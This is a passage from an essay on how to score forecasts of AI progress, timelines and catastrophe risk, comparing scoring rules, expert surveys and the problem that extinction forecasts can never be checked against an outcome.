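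Metaculus has a longer record. It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, and rejected a claim that this was close to chance. Its forecasters did better on numerical questions, with the CRPS of 0.096 mentioned in the third section, which Metaculus argued is harder to explain by luck than the Brier score. How good 0.096 is depends on the ranges that the question writers chose. On a question whose range runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly scores 0.083 if the outcome lands in the middle and 0.333 if it lands at either end.

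*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examines 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Open Philanthropy reports an average log score of 0.701 for these questions, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better). The gap may reflect harder questions rather than worse forecasting. A 2021 check found weak evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting fast progress, but the later error was in the opposite direction.

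Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded a survey whose median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some respondents hadn't extrapolated existing trends. The accuracy of a median doesn't show whether the respondents' ranges were any good.

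In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts he had made for an expert panel in August 2025. Three outcomes were inside his intervals or on course to be, and two were far above them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. Perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would still miss two or more outcomes in five about a quarter of the time, so this sample is too small to judge whether his intervals were the right width, though both misses were underestimates.

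Forecasts about famous mathematical problems were off by more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such an unsolved problem. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

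*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had asked experts for the chance that AI would substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. They gave 60%, which earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16. Two experts who both gave 60% would earn the same score even if one expected a solution in 2026 and the other thought it likely only in the late 2030s, because the score depends only on the probability they gave for 2040.

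### What a median date leaves out

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In such an explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

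Quoting only Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation would suggest that he has no near-term worries, though he gives a 20% chance of an early intelligence explosion. The two numbers don't belong on one curve, because an intelligence explosion and full automation are different events, but they are related. Suppose, for illustration, that every early explosion would lead to full automation by 2040. Those futures would supply 20 of the 50 percentage points, leaving 30 to come from the other 80% of futures, so the chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion would be only 37.5%. The 2040 median would then fall between a group of very early dates and a group of mostly later ones, and a plan built around that year would suit neither.

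Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, human decisions ceasing to matter, and everyone's death. The time between two of these events can matter more than the date of either. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but argues that it doesn't show how quickly an AI that is superhuman at that research would become superhuman at everything else. That transition may depend on slow work such as collecting data in other fields.

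A condition attached to a forecast can also shift its median. In spring 2026 the expert panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60% for the same years, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

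The AI Futures Project publishes quantiles for its forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last two columns of the table below give twice the average pinball loss for each forecast, supposing the automated coder arrives in January 2029.

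| Forecaster | p10 | p50 | p90 | Score in years | Score on a log scale of waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 1.53 | 0.28 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 3.22 | 0.39 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead have the same p10, but their medians are 14 months apart and their p90s are almost 20 years apart. If the automated coder arrives in January 2029, Halstead's median is exactly right, but Kokotajlo scores better when errors are measured in years. Halstead's p90 is 21 years too late, and although the score counts only a tenth of that error, it outweighs all the others. Halstead scores better on the log scale. Both versions of the score are proper, and an evaluator who chose between them after the event could pick the winner.

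Readers can also misread a single date by taking a forecaster's most likely year for the median. In a note later added to the same group's scenario, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long right tail, its most likely value usually comes before its median. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This compares progress with one imagined path, so it can't show whether the group's distributions were too narrow or too wide.

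### Updating a distribution, and scoring it early

By November the group had changed its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI able to replace those researchers arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

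Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. Kokotajlo's model-based distribution from August, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The update kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

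A forecaster who had published only a median could not have done this. But the result depends on a small part of the model that had not been tested before, and the model had been wrong about the most recent step. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The surprise is also less certain than a miss on a benchmark, because METR was estimating a quantity that nobody observes directly, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3.

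Evaluators need not wait for the event to score a distribution of dates. Let T be the date when it happens and D today's date. For every earlier date x, it is already known whether the event had happened, so the part of the CRPS up to D can be computed:

$$\int_{t_0}^{D}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{T\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where t₀ is the date of the forecast. This is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1 up to D and 0 after it, so it is proper if the evaluator fixes D in advance.

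If we draw straight lines between the August quantiles, the chance of an automated coder by 1 January 2028 is about 53% for Kokotajlo, 30% for Halstead and 19% for Lifland. Their Brier scores for that date will be 0.28, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively if none has arrived by then, and 0.22, 0.49 and 0.66 if one has. This tests the forecasts within 17 months of being made, but it covers only the early part of each curve, so it can't show whether Lifland was right to leave a 10% chance for dates after October 2070.

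All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do, the condition fails and there is nothing to score.

### A catastrophe gives almost no feedback

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%, each spreading the risk evenly over the years. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given that outcome a 98.6% chance and the second 99.9%. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now put 50.3% on the second and 49.7% on the first.

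A catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence, but if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Evaluators can therefore score forecasts only in futures where people survive. This is the weighting by outcome that the fourth section showed to be improper, with a weight of zero on extinction. Forecasters get the best score under it by reporting a risk of zero, because nobody could ever show that report to be wrong.

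High probabilities over short periods are easier to check. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that AI developers will, within a year, have a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Suppose a rival says 1%, and we start with even odds on which of the two is the better forecaster. If the year passes without such a system, the odds move to about 60–40 in the rival's favour. If one appears, they move to 33 to 1 in Christiano's. But that forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and the estimate of harm has no such deadline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts it at a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

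Christiano wants developers to pause some of their research, and a pause would cancel both conditions. Acting on such a warning therefore makes it less likely that anyone can score it.

### Does skill on nearer questions carry over?

One substitute for scoring forecasts of catastrophe is to trust the people who score best on questions that resolve soon. The institute tested this approach with the 2022 tournament, comparing participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on those questions gave little reason to favour either the worried or the unworried participants.

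This doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why a no-change rule did well. Success on them shows that a forecaster expects little to change, but a catastrophe would be a large change. The groups also differed little in accuracy, so a correlation between accuracy and anything else would be hard to detect. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, includes harder cases, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

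A deeper obstacle is that a risk estimate is usually a product of several probabilities, and questions that resolve sooner tend to test only the first. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2035. One thinks there is a 2% chance that it would then cause a disaster, and the other thinks 60%. Their overall risk estimates are 1% and 30%, and no number of questions about benchmarks would show which is better.

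Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by extending trends in technical progress, and did worse on politics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a similar problem at scale. About one million resolved forecasts from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

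### A distribution over the size of harm

Evaluators could instead ask how much harm AI will do, which would let them score forecasts against small and medium harms. The closest question in the expert panel is about the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave 35% to level 8 (electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). Superforecasters gave almost the same numbers.

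A forecast across levels of AI impact is a whole distribution, but it measures only impact, and a level 10 could be wonderful or fatal. Impact is also a matter of judgement, so a later group of people would have to settle the answer. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misrepresented a question that the panel's own later views would resolve, and the institute revised the text after readers objected.

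Forecasters J and K both give a 10% chance that the costliest AI incident of a year will exceed $1 billion. Both think the chance of exceeding any larger amount follows a power law, with a tail index of 1 for J and ½ for K.

| Cost of the year's worst incident | J's probability | K's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Over $10 billion | 1% | 3.2% |
| Over $100 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
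| Over $1 trillion | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Over $10 trillion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 100 at $10 trillion. If K is right, a yearly yes-or-no question at $10 billion would take about 200 years to give K an expected log-score lead of 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. Scoring the size of every loss above $1 billion would cut that to about 100 years, which is still too long to be practical.

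How soon an evaluator could compare two such tail indices depends on the number of incidents above the threshold, and about ten are enough in this example. If incidents costing over $1 million happen every week, the comparison could be made within three months. The result would apply to $10 trillion incidents only if the same power law holds across seven powers of ten. That might be a reasonable guess for ordinary accidents and fraud. But an AI escaping human control may be a different kind of event from a payment system failing, and then small incidents would provide little information about it.

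The weather results in the fifth section are encouraging only because that condition holds for weather. Record heat comes from the same atmosphere as ordinary heat, and forecasters have historical data to check their predictions against.

### Simulations and consistency

Replaying a simulated world many times would solve the sample-size problem, and it could show which people or AI systems treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero. But it tests whether they can reason about rare events when the rules are known, and forecasters who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about what the rules are. The AI Futures Project's model can be replayed any number of times, but in August it still gave a probability of less than 4% to what its makers believed had happened by November.

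We can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another before the outcome is known. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050, or than the chance of extinction by 2100 if extinction counts as a catastrophe.

The way that a probability changes over time is testable too. Suppose a forecaster's successive probabilities for an event are p₀, p₁ and so on, ending at 1 or 0 when it resolves. A rational forecaster doesn't expect the next change to go in either particular direction, since otherwise they should make it now. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their squares add up, on average, to

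$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2=p_0(1-p_0).$$

Someone who starts at 10% has an expected total of squared changes of 0.09. If they go to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and down to 10% again, the total is 0.16. One person can exceed the average by chance, but if a large group does, its members are probably overreacting to news. If a group reacts too little, its estimates keep moving in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By August it had moved to November 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the autumn's changes came from people catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. A few moves by one person prove little, and the formula applies to probabilities for a fixed date, not to medians.

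Consistency checks can reveal bad reasoning, but they can't show that a forecaster is right, because one who always says 0.01% and one who always says 90% both pass all of them.

### Judging forecasters after an incident

If a serious AI incident happens, people will ask who predicted it, and because of the forecaster's dilemma, whoever gave the highest probability will look best. Suppose the true chance of a loss above $10 billion is 5% a year. A calibrated forecaster says 5% every year and an alarmist says 50%. In a year with such a loss, the alarmist gets the better log score, 0.69 against 3.00 (lower is better). Over 20 years with one such loss, the calibrated forecaster scores 4.0 in total and the alarmist 13.9.

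Years without an incident can also mislead. A forecast of a 5% risk each year implies an 86% chance of no incident in three years, so three such years are little evidence against it. A fair comparison uses questions and periods fixed in advance and counts every year.

The record on AI progress has a milder form of this problem. Writers began grading AI forecasts after progress had surprised people, and the forecasters who look best are those who expected the fastest change. They may have understood AI better, and Todd's review does compare several groups on the same questions. But the climate forecasts show that a tendency to expect fast change can also produce the worst scores.

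### The case for using no number

There is a serious argument that nobody should score probabilities of catastrophe or use them at all. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest only if they eventually receive a score, and for extinction they never will. Someone who wants attention can say 50%, and someone with a product to sell can say 0.1%, without a scoring penalty. There are also no similar past events from which to estimate a frequency. Averaging such numbers produces a figure that looks like a measurement but may mostly reflect who answered the survey. Taleb's objection that a probability doesn't tell anyone what to do without the size of the loss also applies here.

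The strongest argument for stating a probability is that decisions depend on a judgement of risk even when nobody gives a number. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster acts as if the risk, multiplied by the damage, were smaller than the cost of prevention. Leaving out the number keeps that judgement but makes it harder to criticise. If a forecaster says 10% and gives a date, a definition and a list of assumptions, critics can find the step they disagree with. Opponents of stating a number can answer that a rule doesn't need one. For example, a law could require certain tests before anyone releases a model above a certain capability. But whoever sets the threshold still has to decide which dangers are likely enough to justify the cost of testing.

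The argument against scoring forecasts of human extinction is stronger than the argument against using them. A leaderboard that included the chance of extinction by 2100 would reward low probabilities, because people could only see the scores if extinction hadn't happened. The forecast can still be useful as a statement of someone's judgement if the reader knows that no track record supports it. How much weight it deserves depends on the reasons given for it and on how accurate its author has been on the parts that can be checked, such as when AI reaches the capabilities the forecast assumes.
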